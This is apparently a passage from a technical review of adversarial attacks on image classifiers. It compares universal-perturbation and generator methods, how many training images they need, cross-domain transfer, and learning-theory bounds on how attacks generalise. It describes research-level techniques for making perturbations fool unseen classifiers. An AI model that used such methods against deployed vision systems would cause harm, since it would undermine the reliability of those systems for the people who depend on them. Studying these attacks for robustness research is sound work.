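| Sum of signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Values 1 and 4 have the largest total gradients, yet they end up where they started because a tiny negative entry in one batch cancels a large positive entry in the other. Liu and colleagues call this "gradient vanishing", although the gradients themselves are not small, as they would be in the more common use of the term.

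Liu and colleagues found that the success rate rose with batch size at first, but fell when the batches became too large. Larger batches should help because they give steadier gradients and need fewer sign steps per pass through the data. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to sharp optima, which are perturbations with a high loss on the training images that drops steeply if the images or the classifier change slightly. The noise in small batches may help the search escape from them. That explanation comes from research on training classifiers, and the batch-size comparison doesn't measure sharpness. With a fixed number of passes, larger batches also mean fewer updates, which could produce the same fall. The success rate was also an average over five classifiers, so some of the fall may be due to the perturbation working less well on new classifiers rather than on new images.

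Hayes and Danezis saw no notable difference between batch sizes from 16 to 128 when training the UAN. Their optimiser averages recent gradients before each step, so the cancellation shown in the table probably affects it less.

### Experiments on the number of training images

Hayes and Danezis also trained UANs on subsets of CIFAR-10 and tested them on validation images against ResNet-101. With 50 training images, five from each class, the attack succeeded on 17.1% of the validation images. With 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images, it succeeded on 80.2%, and with the full set of 50,000, on 85.1%. ResNet-101 mislabels 6.25% of the validation images without any attack, so the attack trained on 50 images added about 11 percentage points.

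The paper nevertheless concludes that the number of training images does not significantly affect the UAN's ability to learn. This is hard to reconcile with a rise from 17.1% to 80.2%. The claim is reasonable only for large training sets. The error rate rises by about five points between 10,000 and 50,000 images, and hardly changes between 40,000 and 50,000.

The 17.1% result also doesn't show how much the generator overfitted. Hayes and Danezis trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs with batches of 128. If they kept these settings for the subsets, 50 images would fit in one batch and the generator would get 500 updates, compared with about 195,000 on the full set, so it may have been undertrained. The success rate on the 50 training images would settle this, but the paper reports only validation results for this experiment.

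Mopuri and colleagues ran a similar test with NAG, using the same number of images from each ImageNet class. The surrogate was ResNet-152. All figures are fooling rates in percent, and the last column gives the average over three other classifiers.

| Training images | ResNet-152 (white-box) | Other classifiers (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.5 | 39.5 |
| 2,000 | 73.2 | 45.1 |
| 4,000 | 78.2 | 51.9 |
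| 10,000 | 87.2 | 62.9 |
| 50,000 | 91.2 | 67.5 |

The number of images clearly matters here, and even going from 10,000 to 50,000 adds four points. Part of the effect may again come from shorter training. NAG trains for at most 100 epochs, so a set of 1,000 images supplies at most 100,000 training examples, counting repeats. The runs on 10,000 images needed far more than that to level off.

The number of training images an attack needs also depends on how much it may change each image. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues trained universal attacks on GoogLeNet that could add noise, slightly warp the image, or both. With noise of up to 0.04 of the pixel range, about 10 on the usual 0-255 scale, the attack needed 4,000 images to reach a success rate of around 80%. When the attack could also warp the image, 1,000 images were enough to reach that rate with noise of up to 0.03, and gave a rate above 95%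 with noise of up to 0.04.

### Stochastic gradient aggregation

Liu and colleagues designed stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA) to keep the noise of small batches without taking a sign step for each batch. SGA optimises the pixels of a universal perturbation directly, without a generator, but the problem of fitting a limited set of images is the same. One update of the perturbation δ works as follows.

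1. The training code takes a large batch of 250 images and makes a temporary copy of δ.
2. It draws a small batch from the 250, with 10 images for the VGG and ResNet classifiers, and computes the average gradient of the loss at the temporary copy.
3. It adds this gradient, with its magnitudes intact, to a running total.
4. It moves the temporary copy one sign step in the direction of the gradient and clips it to the perturbation budget.
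5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new small batches. For batches of 10 there are 100 repetitions, so each image comes up four times on average.
6. It discards the temporary copy and moves the real δ by one sign step, using the sign of the running total.

In the four-value example above, step 6 would increase all four values. The temporary copy also helps because it makes the code collect gradients at many points around δ. A direction that helps only at one sharp peak is then less likely to remain after the gradients are summed.

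SGA computes many more gradients than SPGD, which could by itself explain its better results. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the inner steps but using the final temporary copy as the new δ. This version computes as many gradients as SGA but takes the sign of each one, and it did clearly worse.

With 500 training images, SGA fooled the surrogate on 78.6% of ImageNet's validation images, averaged over five classifiers, compared with 63.0% for SPGD. With 10,000 training images, the averages were 95.3% and 92.8%, so SGA's advantage shrank from about 16 points to 2.5.

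### Dynamic maximin optimisation

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, take a different approach and make the training problem harder. Before each update they alter both the classifier and the images so that the classifier becomes more confident in its original answers. The perturbation then has to overcome that extra confidence. In their notation the objective is

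max over δ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θᵢ*(xᵢ* + δ), yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the classifier's original label for image xᵢ. The pair (θᵢ*, xᵢ*) is the combination of classifier weights and image with the lowest loss for yᵢ, among weights within an L2 distance ρ of the original weights and images within r of the original image.

Finding a separate classifier for every image would take too much memory, so the method, called DM-UAP, uses one altered classifier per batch. Training runs for 20 epochs with batches of 125 images, and an update in epoch t has these steps.

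1. The code sets the allowed distances to tρ/20 for the weights and tr/20 for the images. They start small and reach their full size in the last epoch.
2. It copies the original classifier and takes 10 gradient steps on the copy's weights, lowering the loss on the unperturbed batch.
3. It takes 10 gradient steps on the images themselves, lowering the altered classifier's loss on them.
4. It adds δ to the altered images, passes them through the altered classifier and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
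5. It updates δ to raise the loss, using Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and sets a separate step size for each value. Then it clips δ to the budget.
6. It discards the altered classifier and images, and starts the next batch from the originals.

Unlike in joint training, the classifier does not learn to resist the perturbation, because its weight changes depend only on unperturbed images and are undone after each batch. But the loss becomes harder to raise as the allowed distances grow, so the attack loss can fall from one epoch to the next even if the perturbation has not become weaker.

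The order of steps 2 and 3 mattered. With 500 training images, altering the classifier first and the images second worked better than altering neither on all five classifiers. Alternating between the two at every step worked worse than altering neither. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the classifier has to learn from unaltered images because otherwise it drifts away from the real data.

The next table gives their white-box fooling rates on ImageNet's validation images with an L-infinity budget of 10, averaged over AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. AT-UAP is an earlier method that alters the images but not the classifier.

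| Method | 500 training images | 10,000 training images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 56.5% | 81.9% | 25.4 |
| SPGD | 60.4% | 91.7% | 31.3 |
| SGA | 77.9% | 94.5% | 16.6 |
| AT-UAP | 86.6% | 94.7% | 8.1 |
| DM-UAP | 92.3% | 95.9% | 3.6 |

The four methods without a generator are within about four points of one another when trained on 10,000 images, but up to 32 points apart when trained on 500. DM-UAP loses very little with the smaller set, so 500 images evidently contain most of the information that a good universal perturbation needs. However, DM-UAP requires more computation, taking 2 hours 21 minutes on VGG-16 compared with 28 minutes for SPGD.

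### Why the studies disagree

Contrary to NAG's table, Weng and colleagues found that the number of ImageNet training images had little effect on attacks against ResNet-50, even when they used only 100 images. This was true of both universal perturbations and image-dependent generators, and also of targeted attacks with "grey owl" as the target class. They infer that these perturbations depend on the classifier and hardly at all on the data.

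The loss probably doesn't explain the conflict. In their non-targeted test, Weng and colleagues increased the cross-entropy with the original label, and SPGD does the same with a cap. The type of attack doesn't explain it either, since Weng and colleagues tested both targeted and non-targeted attacks and saw little effect in each.

The choice of classifier makes the disagreement harder to explain. In the experiments by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, cutting the training set from 10,000 images to 500 lowered SPGD's fooling rate by 7 percentage points on AlexNet and by 71 points on ResNet-152, from 90.3% to 18.9%. ResNet-152 is a deeper relative of ResNet-50, so one would expect Weng and colleagues to have seen a large effect too. The 18.9% is also about what plain noise achieved on ResNet-50 at the same budget in the earlier noise table, so that SPGD run learned almost nothing that worked on new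 images.

The optimiser is a more likely cause. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also attacked AlexNet and VGG-16 together, running SPGD with and without momentum, which adds a share of the previous gradients to the current one before taking the sign. Momentum raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 58.5% to 86.1% with 500 images, but only from 96.5% to 97.5% with 10,000. Momentum adds no images, so most of the 38-point gap between plain SPGD's results with 500 and 10,000 images came from poor use of the 500 images. Weng and colleagues trained with Adam, which includes momentum. AT-UAP and DM-UAP, the two methods that held up best in the table, also used Adam.

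Adam can't be the whole explanation, because NAG's generators were also trained with it and still reached only 61.5% with 1,000 images. The number of updates may account for some of the rest. With 20 epochs and batches of 125, training takes 80 updates on 500 images and 1,600 on 10,000. Weng and colleagues used five epochs and batches of 20 in their main experiments, which gives 5,000 updates on 20,000 images but only 25 on 100 images. A generator with random initial weights is unlikely to learn a strong attack in 25 updates, so they may have trained for more epochs on the small sets, but they don't report whether they did. If they kept the number of updates at 5,000, their test varied only the number of images, whereas the others may also have varied the amount of training.

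Differences in implementation also affect results. With 500 training images and the same budget, Liu and colleagues report a fooling rate of 57.1% for GAP on GoogLeNet, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues report 33.3%. A single run on one random set of 500 images is therefore weak evidence about any method.

My reading of these results could change if someone trained the same attack on 100, 500 and 10,000 images, with several random subsets of each size and the same number of updates each time, and reported success on the training images as well as on new ones.

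### Training on another kind of image

If a perturbation depended heavily on the content of its training images, a generator trained on paintings should do badly on photographs. Naseer and colleagues tested this directly in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained image-dependent generators against ImageNet classifiers, using about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 1.2 million ImageNet images, then tested each generator on ImageNet's validation images. The table gives white-box fooling rates in percent at an L-infinity budget of 10.

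| Surrogate | Paintings | Comics | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.58 | 99.83 | 99.75 |
| VGG-19 | 99.61 | 99.76 | 99.80 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.03 | 94.18 | 99.02 |

On VGG-16, training on paintings instead of ImageNet lowered the success rate by 0.17 points. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so the results at a smaller perturbation budget of 7 are more informative. At that budget, the VGG-16 generator reached 95.3% when trained on paintings, 99.2% on comics and 98.6% on ImageNet. The Inception-v3 generator reached 98.0% when trained on paintings and 91.0% on ImageNet. Training on the same kind of image as the test set gave no consistent advantage.

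This is probably because the gradients come from a classifier trained on ImageNet. The shared direction s from the earlier calculation is mostly a property of the classifier, so any large and varied set of images is good enough to estimate it. Weng and colleagues describe earlier work consistent with this explanation, in which the classifier's output follows a universal perturbation added to an image, and the image acts more like noise.

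Their comparison of ImageNet with COCO, another collection of photographs, mostly agrees. With the negative cross-entropy loss, image-dependent generators averaged 98.9% after training on either. But with a loss based on the margin between the original class and its closest rival, universal perturbations for ResNet-50 fell from 87.3% with ImageNet to 72.9% with COCO. So the kind of image can matter for some losses. None of these experiments tested a change of domain with only a few hundred images.

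Training without any images can give much lower fooling rates. Fast Feature Fool, a 2017 method that uses no training images, optimises a universal perturbation to produce strong activations inside the classifier. Naseer and colleagues list its fooling rate on VGG-16 as 47.1%. Weng and colleagues used a similar loss but added the perturbation to real images during training, and reached 95.8% with ImageNet and 95.7% with COCO.

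## Mathematical bounds on how well an attack generalises

Learning theory has standard tools for bounding the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. These bounds hold with high probability, shrink as the number of examples grows, and are looser for networks flexible enough to fit many different patterns. In *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wang and Farnia (2023) proved a bound of this kind for adversarial attacks computed directly from a surrogate classifier, without a generator. Their bound covers how well such attacks generalise from sample images to new images.

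### The transfer score

An attack, in this theory, is a rule δ that takes an image x and its label y and returns a perturbation. Wang and Farnia score the rule against a whole class of classifiers f_v, where v stands for the weights:

L(δ) = min over v of E[ℓ(f_v(x + δ(x, y)), y)]

Here ℓ is the loss and E is the average over the true distribution of images. The score is high only if every classifier in the class has a high loss on the perturbed images, including one trained on those very images. L̂(δ) is the same quantity with the average taken over n sample images, and the generalisation error of the attack is

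ε_gen(δ) = L̂(δ) − L(δ)

In the following example the class has only two classifiers, A and B, and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

| | A | B | Score (the lower of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on 10 sample images | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Loss on all images | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Difference | −0.10 | 0.30 | **0.10** |

The generalisation error is 0.10, while the image generalisation gap used so far is −10 points for A and 30 points for B. They differ because the image gap keeps the classifier fixed, whereas the best classifier in the transfer score can change between the sample and the true distribution.

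Taking the minimum over classifiers also affects the sign of ε_gen. If the attack was fixed before the sample was drawn, ε_gen is zero or negative on average, because the lowest sample loss is partly due to chance. For example, if classifiers A and B both have a true loss of 0.60 but sample losses of 0.50 and 0.70, the sample score is 0.50 and the attack looks weaker than it is. Fitting the attack to the same sample pushes ε_gen up. If the class contains networks large enough to memorise all n perturbed images, the sample score is close to zero whatever the attack, so any useful theorem has to limit the class.

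This set-up comes from the adversarial example game that Bose and colleagues proposed in 2020, in which the attacker commits to a rule first and the classifier then adapts. Wang and Yu's objective for joint training reverses this order, and the two orders may have different solutions.

### Attacks derived from a smooth surrogate

The theorem covers what Wang and Farnia call λ-optimal attacks. For a surrogate classifier h_w with weights w, the λ-optimal attack is the rule that maximises

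E[ℓ(h_w(x + δ(x, y)), y)] − (λ/2) · E[‖δ(x, y)‖²]

The penalty replaces a fixed perturbation budget, and a larger λ gives smaller perturbations. The perturbation of one image does not depend on that of another, so the problem splits into a separate search for each image.

Wang and Farnia assume that the surrogate's loss is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved in image space. The penalty then outweighs any upward curvature of the loss, and each image has a single best perturbation, which satisfies

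δ = (1/λ) · ∇ℓ(h_w(x + δ), y)

Suppose the loss for a single-pixel image has a slope of 2 at the original value and a curvature of 5. With λ = 10, the best perturbation is 2/(10 − 5) = 0.4. The slope at the new value is 2 + 5 × 0.4 = 4, and 4/10 is again 0.4, as the formula requires. If the curvature were 9.8, the perturbation would be 2/(10 − 9.8) = 10, and a small change to the surrogate's weights could change it a lot. The theorem therefore requires a margin τ between the curvature and λ.

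Because each set of surrogate weights determines exactly one attack δ*_w, Wang and Farnia can measure the variety of possible attacks by the variety of possible surrogates. The surrogate's weights do not determine a generator's weights in this way.

### The theorem

With probability at least 1 − ω over the n sample images, the following holds for every surrogate in the class at once:

ε_gen(δ*_w) ≤ O( c · √(log(1/ω)/n) + (B + L_w/λ) · (R_V + L_w R_w/τ²) · log n · log D / n )

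O(·) hides a constant factor. The other symbols are:

- c is the largest value the loss can take, and D is the largest dimension of any weight matrix.
- B is an upper limit on the norm of the data matrix, which has one image in each row.
- L_w is the product, over the surrogate's layers, of γᵢ‖Wᵢ‖₂. The spectral norm ‖Wᵢ‖₂ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix Wᵢ can stretch a vector, and γᵢ limits the slope and curvature of the layer's activation function. L_w limits how fast the surrogate's output can change with the image, and no perturbation has a norm above L_w/λ.
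- R_w is the surrogate's capacity, (Σᵢ Πⱼ≤ᵢ γⱼ‖Wⱼ‖₂) · (Σᵢ (‖Wᵢᵀ‖₂,₁/‖Wᵢ‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2). The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ adds up the L2 norms of a matrix's rows.
- R_V is the largest capacity of any target classifier in the class. For a target with weight matrices Vᵢ and activation slopes of at most ξᵢ, the capacity is (Πᵢ ξᵢ‖Vᵢ‖₂) · (Σᵢ (‖Vᵢᵀ‖₂,₁/‖Vᵢ‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The first term accounts for chance in drawing the sample. The second grows with the surrogate's weight norms and with the flexibility of the target class. Since L_w is a product, small differences per layer compound. With eight layers and γᵢ = 1, L_w is 1 if every spectral norm is 1, and about 8.2 if every spectral norm is 1.3. R_V depends on the most flexible member of the target class, so it can be large even if the classifier under attack is simple.

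The safety margin also limits how strong the attack can be. The theorem requires λ(1 − τ) to be at least L_w · Σᵢ Πⱼ≤ᵢ γⱼ‖Wⱼ‖₂, and the last term of that sum is L_w itself. Every perturbation therefore has a norm below 1/L_w, so the attack cannot raise the surrogate's loss by as much as 1 on any image. Cross-entropy has to be divided by √2 to meet the theorem's limit on how fast the loss may change. If the true class starts with a probability of 99%, the attack can then lower it to about 24% at most. This is enough to change some labels, but the theorem does not cover stronger attacks.

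### How fast the bound shrinks

The second term shrinks more slowly than 1/n because B also grows with n. The theorem extends a bound for ordinary classifiers from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017). *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* defines the norm of the data as √(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²). Under this definition, if every image has a norm of 28, B is 2,800 for 10,000 images and 5,600 for 40,000, so four times as many images halve B/n instead of quartering it. Wang and Farnia define matrix norms as spectral norms, which changes the value of B but not its growth, since the spectral norm of a large set of images also rises in proportion to √n.

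The perturbations need the same correction. Each has a norm of at most L_w/λ, so a matrix of n perturbations can have a norm as large as √n · L_w/λ. The published proof uses L_w/λ for the whole matrix, which looks like a mistake. With the √n included, the second term falls roughly as log n/√n, so increasing the number of images from 10,000 to 40,000 reduces it by about 42%.

For realistic networks, the bound is probably far too large to be informative. A generalisation error can never exceed c, so the bound is informative only when it is below c. For a target classifier with eight 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrices that each preserve the length of every vector, and activation slopes of at most 1, all the spectral norms are 1, yet R_V is about 22,600. With 25,000 images of norm 28, B/n is 0.18, and the product of R_V and B/n is about 4,000 before the logarithms are included. Wang and Farnia do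 not report the bound's value for any trained network. They use the theorem as a reason to expect that smaller weight norms in the surrogate will help.

Even a tight bound would not show that an attack is strong. For example, a rule that leaves every image unchanged generalises perfectly but never changes the classifier's predictions.

### Experiments with regularised surrogates

Wang and Farnia tested the idea on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained the surrogate on one half of each training set and the target on the other. The surrogates were AlexNet and Inception networks trained on perturbed images, and the targets were VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks trained in the ordinary way. The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterative search over one image's pixels, with 15 steps and an L2 budget of 5% of the average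 image norm.

The surrogate was changed in two ways. Spectral normalisation scales down any weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a cap β. Early stopping selects the version of the surrogate that did best on validation images during training. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for PGD in percent, before and after each change. The accuracy gap is the surrogate's accuracy on perturbed training images minus its accuracy on perturbed test images. Transfer is the target's error rate on perturbed test images, counting only those it labels correctly before perturbation.

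| Surrogate | Change | Accuracy gap | Transfer to VGG-16 | Transfer to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Spectral normalisation | 54.5 → 34.2 | 10.5 → 16.2 | 8.7 → 13.9 |
| AlexNet | Early stopping | 57.9 → 6.1 | 9.8 → 15.4 | 7.7 → 13.6 |
| Inception | Spectral normalisation | 50.8 → 25.8 | 10.4 → 15.0 | 8.4 → 13.4 |
| Inception | Early stopping | 51.7 → 7.3 | 12.7 → 19.8 | 10.4 → 17.2 |

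With the best cap for each case, spectral normalisation narrowed the gap and raised transfer to both targets in all 18 combinations of dataset, surrogate and L2 attack. One of the 18 is probably a copying error, because the single-step results for AlexNet and Inception on SVHN are identical to the last digit. The early-stopping results agree with earlier work on early-stopped surrogates.

However, how much the gap narrows is a poor guide to how much transfer improves. For AlexNet, early stopping narrowed the gap by 52 points and spectral normalisation by 20, yet transfer to VGG-16 rose by just under six points in both cases. In some of the results in Wang and Farnia's supplement, transfer rose as the gap widened or fell as it narrowed. With a single-step L-infinity attack from AlexNet and a cap of 1.6, the gap widened from 59.6 to 63.2 points while transfer to VGG-16 rose from 10.2% to 14.6%.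 With PGD under the same norm and a cap of 3, the gap narrowed from 21.1 to 18.9 points and transfer fell from 44.6% to 42.6%.

Both changes affect more than the gap. Early stopping raised the Inception surrogate's accuracy on perturbed test images from 45.3% to 51.8%, and spectral normalisation directly limits how sharply the loss can vary around an image. Either effect could improve transfer independently of the gap. Training the surrogate on perturbed images also improved transfer about as much as early stopping did. An Inception surrogate trained only on clean images gave 2.4% transfer to VGG-16, compared with 10.6% after training on perturbed images and 11.3% after clean training with early stopping.

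*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) provides evidence against a general rule that more robust surrogates give better transfer. It ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under a strong white-box attack and finds no consistent relation between that accuracy and how well attacks computed on the classifiers transfer. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, so a moderate relation may still exist for some attacks.

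### From the theorem to the experiments

Wang and Farnia measured the surrogate's own accuracy gap and the error of two targets that had never trained on the perturbed images, but not ε_gen, the quantity in the theorem. The error of one such target can be far above the minimum over the class, so success against VGG-16 doesn't imply a high transfer score. Estimating ε_gen would require finding the lowest loss any classifier in the class achieves on the perturbed sample images, doing the same on a much larger fresh set, and taking the difference between the two losses.

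The networks probably don't meet the theorem's conditions either. AlexNet and Inception in their standard forms use ReLU activations, whose slope jumps at zero, whereas the theorem requires surrogates with smooth activations. PGD with a fixed budget also differs from the λ-optimal attack.

The most important difference from perturbation generators is that PGD starts afresh on every test image, so it has no training images to overfit. The results are therefore evidence about choosing a surrogate, which is also useful for training a generator, but they do not show how the generator's own gap depends on its weights or its number of training images.

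### Sampling classifiers instead of images

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, apply the same tools to the other gap. They study attacks that perturb one image against N surrogate classifiers at once, and treat the surrogates as the random sample. Here, a perturbation overfits if it works on those N classifiers but fails on others from the same distribution.

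Let L_P(z) be the average loss on a perturbed image z over the whole distribution of classifiers, and L_E(z) the average over the N surrogates. The attacker can only maximise L_E. The transferability error is L_P(z*) − L_P(z), where z* is the image within the budget that has the highest L_P. If z maximises L_E, this error is at most twice the largest difference between L_P and L_E on any image. The error is based on an average over classifiers, whereas Wang and Farnia's score depends on the most resistant one. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) also averages over classifiers, defining targeted transfer as the probability that a randomly drawn classifier outputs the target class.

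For the squared loss, with labels of +1 and −1, Yao and colleagues split the average loss exactly into two parts:

L_P(z) = (average output − y)² + variance of the outputs

They call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity, and advise attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. The identity is correct, but higher diversity doesn't always mean a more successful attack. Suppose the true label is +1 and the distribution consists of two equally likely classifiers. If both output −0.5, the loss is 2.25 and the attack fools both. If they output −1.5 and +0.5, the average output is unchanged, the variance is 1 and the loss rises to 3.25, but the attack now fools only the first. The variance is also taken over all classifiers in the distribution, so choosing more varied surrogates affects it only through the perturbation they produce.

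Yao and colleagues prove an upper bound that gives a better argument for varied surrogates. Its first term is four times the Rademacher complexity, which measures how strongly the losses of the N surrogates on some image could correlate with plus and minus signs assigned to them at random. For simple feed-forward networks, this complexity is at most proportional to the product of the layers' largest weight norms divided by √N. The second term also shrinks as N grows, but it is larger if the surrogates depend on one another, as they usually do when they learn from similar data and fail on the same hard images. In one worked case, a fixed fraction of the surrogates determines the outcome, and the bound does not approach zero however many surrogates the attacker adds.

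This bound is also loose. For independent surrogates and a loss that never exceeds 1, the second term is √((36/N) · ln(4√2/δ)), where δ is now the allowed failure probability. With ten surrogates and δ = 0.05, the term is 4.1, and it falls below 1 only with more than 170 surrogates.

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks and used up to 18 at a time to attack a ResNet-18. Success rose with the number of surrogates. The variance term was about a tenth of the loss in one set of tests and about a hundredth of the vulnerability term in some CIFAR-10 tests, so diversity as they define it contributed little directly. They also varied a cap on the norm of each weight vector. The attack was weakest at the tightest cap, 0.1, where the attacked networks still classified 92.1% of images correctly on average. It was strongest at a cap of 1.0, where average accuracy fell to 77.9%, and weaker at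 5.0, where accuracy was 80.5%. Smaller norms always tighten the complexity term, but surrogates with very small norms have learned too little to be useful in an attack.

### What a bound for trained generators would need

For a targeted attack on a frozen surrogate, much of the mathematics already exists. The generator and the classifier behind it form one long network, and the attack succeeds when that network outputs the target class t. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues holds for any distribution of labels, including one where every label is t, and it allows fixed functions between the trainable layers. The frozen classifier could be one of these fixed functions. The result would look roughly like this:

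P(attack fails on a new image) ≤ share of training images with margin at most m + Õ( ‖X‖₂ · L_f · R_G / (m·n) + √(log(1/ω)/n) )

The margin is the raw score of t minus the highest other score, and m is any positive threshold. ‖X‖₂ is the norm of the training images, L_f limits how fast the frozen classifier's scores can change, R_G is the generator's capacity, and Õ also hides logarithms. This bound is a sketch and has not been proved. A proof would have to account for scaling the perturbation to the budget and adding it to the original image. It should also use the fact that the budget limits the output even when the generator's weights are very large.

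The simplified model of overfitting from the previous section, with its shared gradient s and R = 100, gives an idea of how loose a bound for universal perturbations would be. In this model, a standard Rademacher argument bounds the average gap between the rise in loss on n training images and on new ones by 2ε‖s‖√((1 + R)/n). In units of ε‖s‖, the bound is 2.8 for 50 images, where the actual gap is 1.15, and 0.20 for 10,000 images, where the actual gap is 0.01. The bound is therefore 20 times too high for the larger set. It doesn't depend on the number of pixels, which fits the finding that far fewer images than pixel values can be enough for training.

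*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses Rademacher complexity for a different kind of learned perturbation, a printed patch trained on many images to defeat object detectors. A complexity bound over sampled images covers only new images from the same distribution. It gives no guarantee for a new detector or a different kind of dataset, although the paper presents its bound as support for success on both unseen detectors and unseen datasets.

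A bound for black-box success has to include both changes. Write the average loss as L̂ on the training images with the N surrogates, L_N on all images with the same surrogates, and L on all images with all classifiers. Then

L̂ − L = (L̂ − L_N) + (L_N − L)

More training images shrink only the first bracket. With a single surrogate, as in most generator training, the second bracket has no averaging and can stay large for any n. The NAG results in the previous section fit this pattern. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 images raised the white-box fooling rate by about 30 points, but the gap between the surrogate and the average of three other classifiers went from 22.0 to 23.7 points. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the success of universal perturbations stops rising once the training set is large enough.

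For a particular target, the second bracket depends on how much the target's loss differs from the surrogate's near the perturbed images. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) includes the largest such difference as a term in its bound. An attacker with no access to the target cannot measure this difference, so a theory has to assume a limit on it, as *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* does for the difference between real classifiers and an ideal one.

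All these bounds hold for every setting of the weights, so they apply at any checkpoint but cannot predict which weights training will reach. Wang and Farnia acknowledge this limitation in their own analysis. The capacity terms may still be useful for following a training run. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the weight norms kept growing, but the distribution of margins stabilised once they divided the margins by the network's capacity and the scale of the data. Growing weights in a generator therefore do not by themselves show that training has failed to converge.

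Testing a single finished generator on held-out images gives a much tighter guarantee than any of these theorems. With 1,000 images, for example, the Hoeffding margin is 4.3 points. The same method would work for new classifiers if one could draw hundreds of them independently from the population that the attack is meant to fool, but published tests usually have a handful of target classifiers, often trained on the same data as the surrogate.

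## How success against other classifiers changes during training

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* shows that a generator can fool its surrogate on almost every image and still fail on half of them against another classifier. The table gives fooling rates in percent at an L-infinity budget of 10, with white-box results in bold. It includes the older universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for comparison.

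| Surrogate | Attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Generator, paintings | **99.58** | 98.97 | 47.90 |
| VGG-16 | Generator, comics | **99.83** | 99.56 | 58.18 |
| VGG-16 | Generator, ImageNet | **99.75** | 99.44 | 52.64 |
| VGG-16 | Older universal perturbation | **78.30** | 73.10 | 63.40 |
| ResNet-152 | Generator, paintings | 86.95 | 85.88 | **98.03** |
| ResNet-152 | Generator, comics | 88.94 | 88.84 | **94.18** |
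| ResNet-152 | Generator, ImageNet | 95.40 | 93.26 | **99.02** |
| ResNet-152 | Older universal perturbation | 47.00 | 45.50 | **84.00** |

The generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 has a transfer gap of 0.6 points to VGG-19 and 51.7 points to ResNet-152. VGG-19 has the same design as VGG-16 with three more layers, so the generator's success against it is little evidence that it will succeed against other designs.

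White-box success is also a poor predictor of which attack will transfer best. The success rates of the three VGG-16 generators differ by no more than 0.25 points on VGG-16, their surrogate, but by about 10 points on ResNet-152. The universal perturbation is more than 20 points weaker on VGG-16 but beats all three on ResNet-152. Once a white-box curve is close to 100%, it cannot show whether transfer is still improving or has started to fall.

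A universal perturbation doesn't always transfer this well. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) trained generators to turn one fixed noise image into one perturbation, and these perturbations worked poorly against unseen ImageNet classifiers. The paper conjectures that a fixed perturbation overfits the surrogates, while a generator that receives fresh noise each time has to learn a range of perturbations. The surrogates had learned from different data than the targets, which makes transfer harder for any attack.

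### Why transfer is lopsided

With paintings as training images, the VGG-16 generator fooled ResNet-152 on 47.9% of images, while the ResNet-152 generator fooled VGG-16 on 87.0%. This 39-point difference is probably partly because VGG classifiers are easier to fool. When Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on paintings against their pneumonia classifier, which is neither a VGG nor a ResNet, it changed 47.1% of VGG-19's labels and 31.5% of ResNet-50's, a smaller difference of 16 points.

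The order is reversed for universal perturbations. The older ones in the table reached 63.4% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 and 47.0% in the opposite direction, and GAP's universal perturbations showed the same order. Some classifiers being easier to fool than others can't alone explain the reversal, because the order would then be the same for every attack. White-box strength doesn't explain it either, because the older perturbations did better on ResNet-152 than on VGG-16, at 84.0% against 78.3%.

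Success varies more when newer architectures are included. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested Naseer and colleagues' method at a budget of 16, with ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. The attack produced error rates between 95.9% and 99.2% on four convolutional networks, but only 38.3% on ViT, a vision transformer that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. A single gradient step on ResNet-50 gave 11.9% on ViT, so the generator did transfer to ViT, but far less than to the convolutional networks.

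### Opposite trends over the epochs

Naseer and colleagues also followed a generator through its training. They trained it on paintings against a normally trained Inception-v3 and tested it on 1,000 ImageNet-style images at a budget of 16. The targets were two Inception-ResNet-v2 (IncRes-v2) classifiers, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Adversarial training adds perturbed images to the training data so that the classifier learns to resist them.

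During training, success rose gradually against the normally trained target and fell against the adversarially trained one. The generator seems to have specialised in normally trained classifiers as a group. Architecture can't explain the difference, because both targets share it. Simple overfitting to Inception-v3 doesn't fit the results either, because it should have reduced success against both targets.

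Naseer and colleagues report similar behaviour on other classifiers. They stopped at ten epochs when attacking normally trained targets, and expected more epochs to improve the results. Ten epochs of about 80,000 paintings is 800,000 images, roughly the number NAG needed to level off. The experiment therefore doesn't show when success stops rising, or whether it eventually falls.

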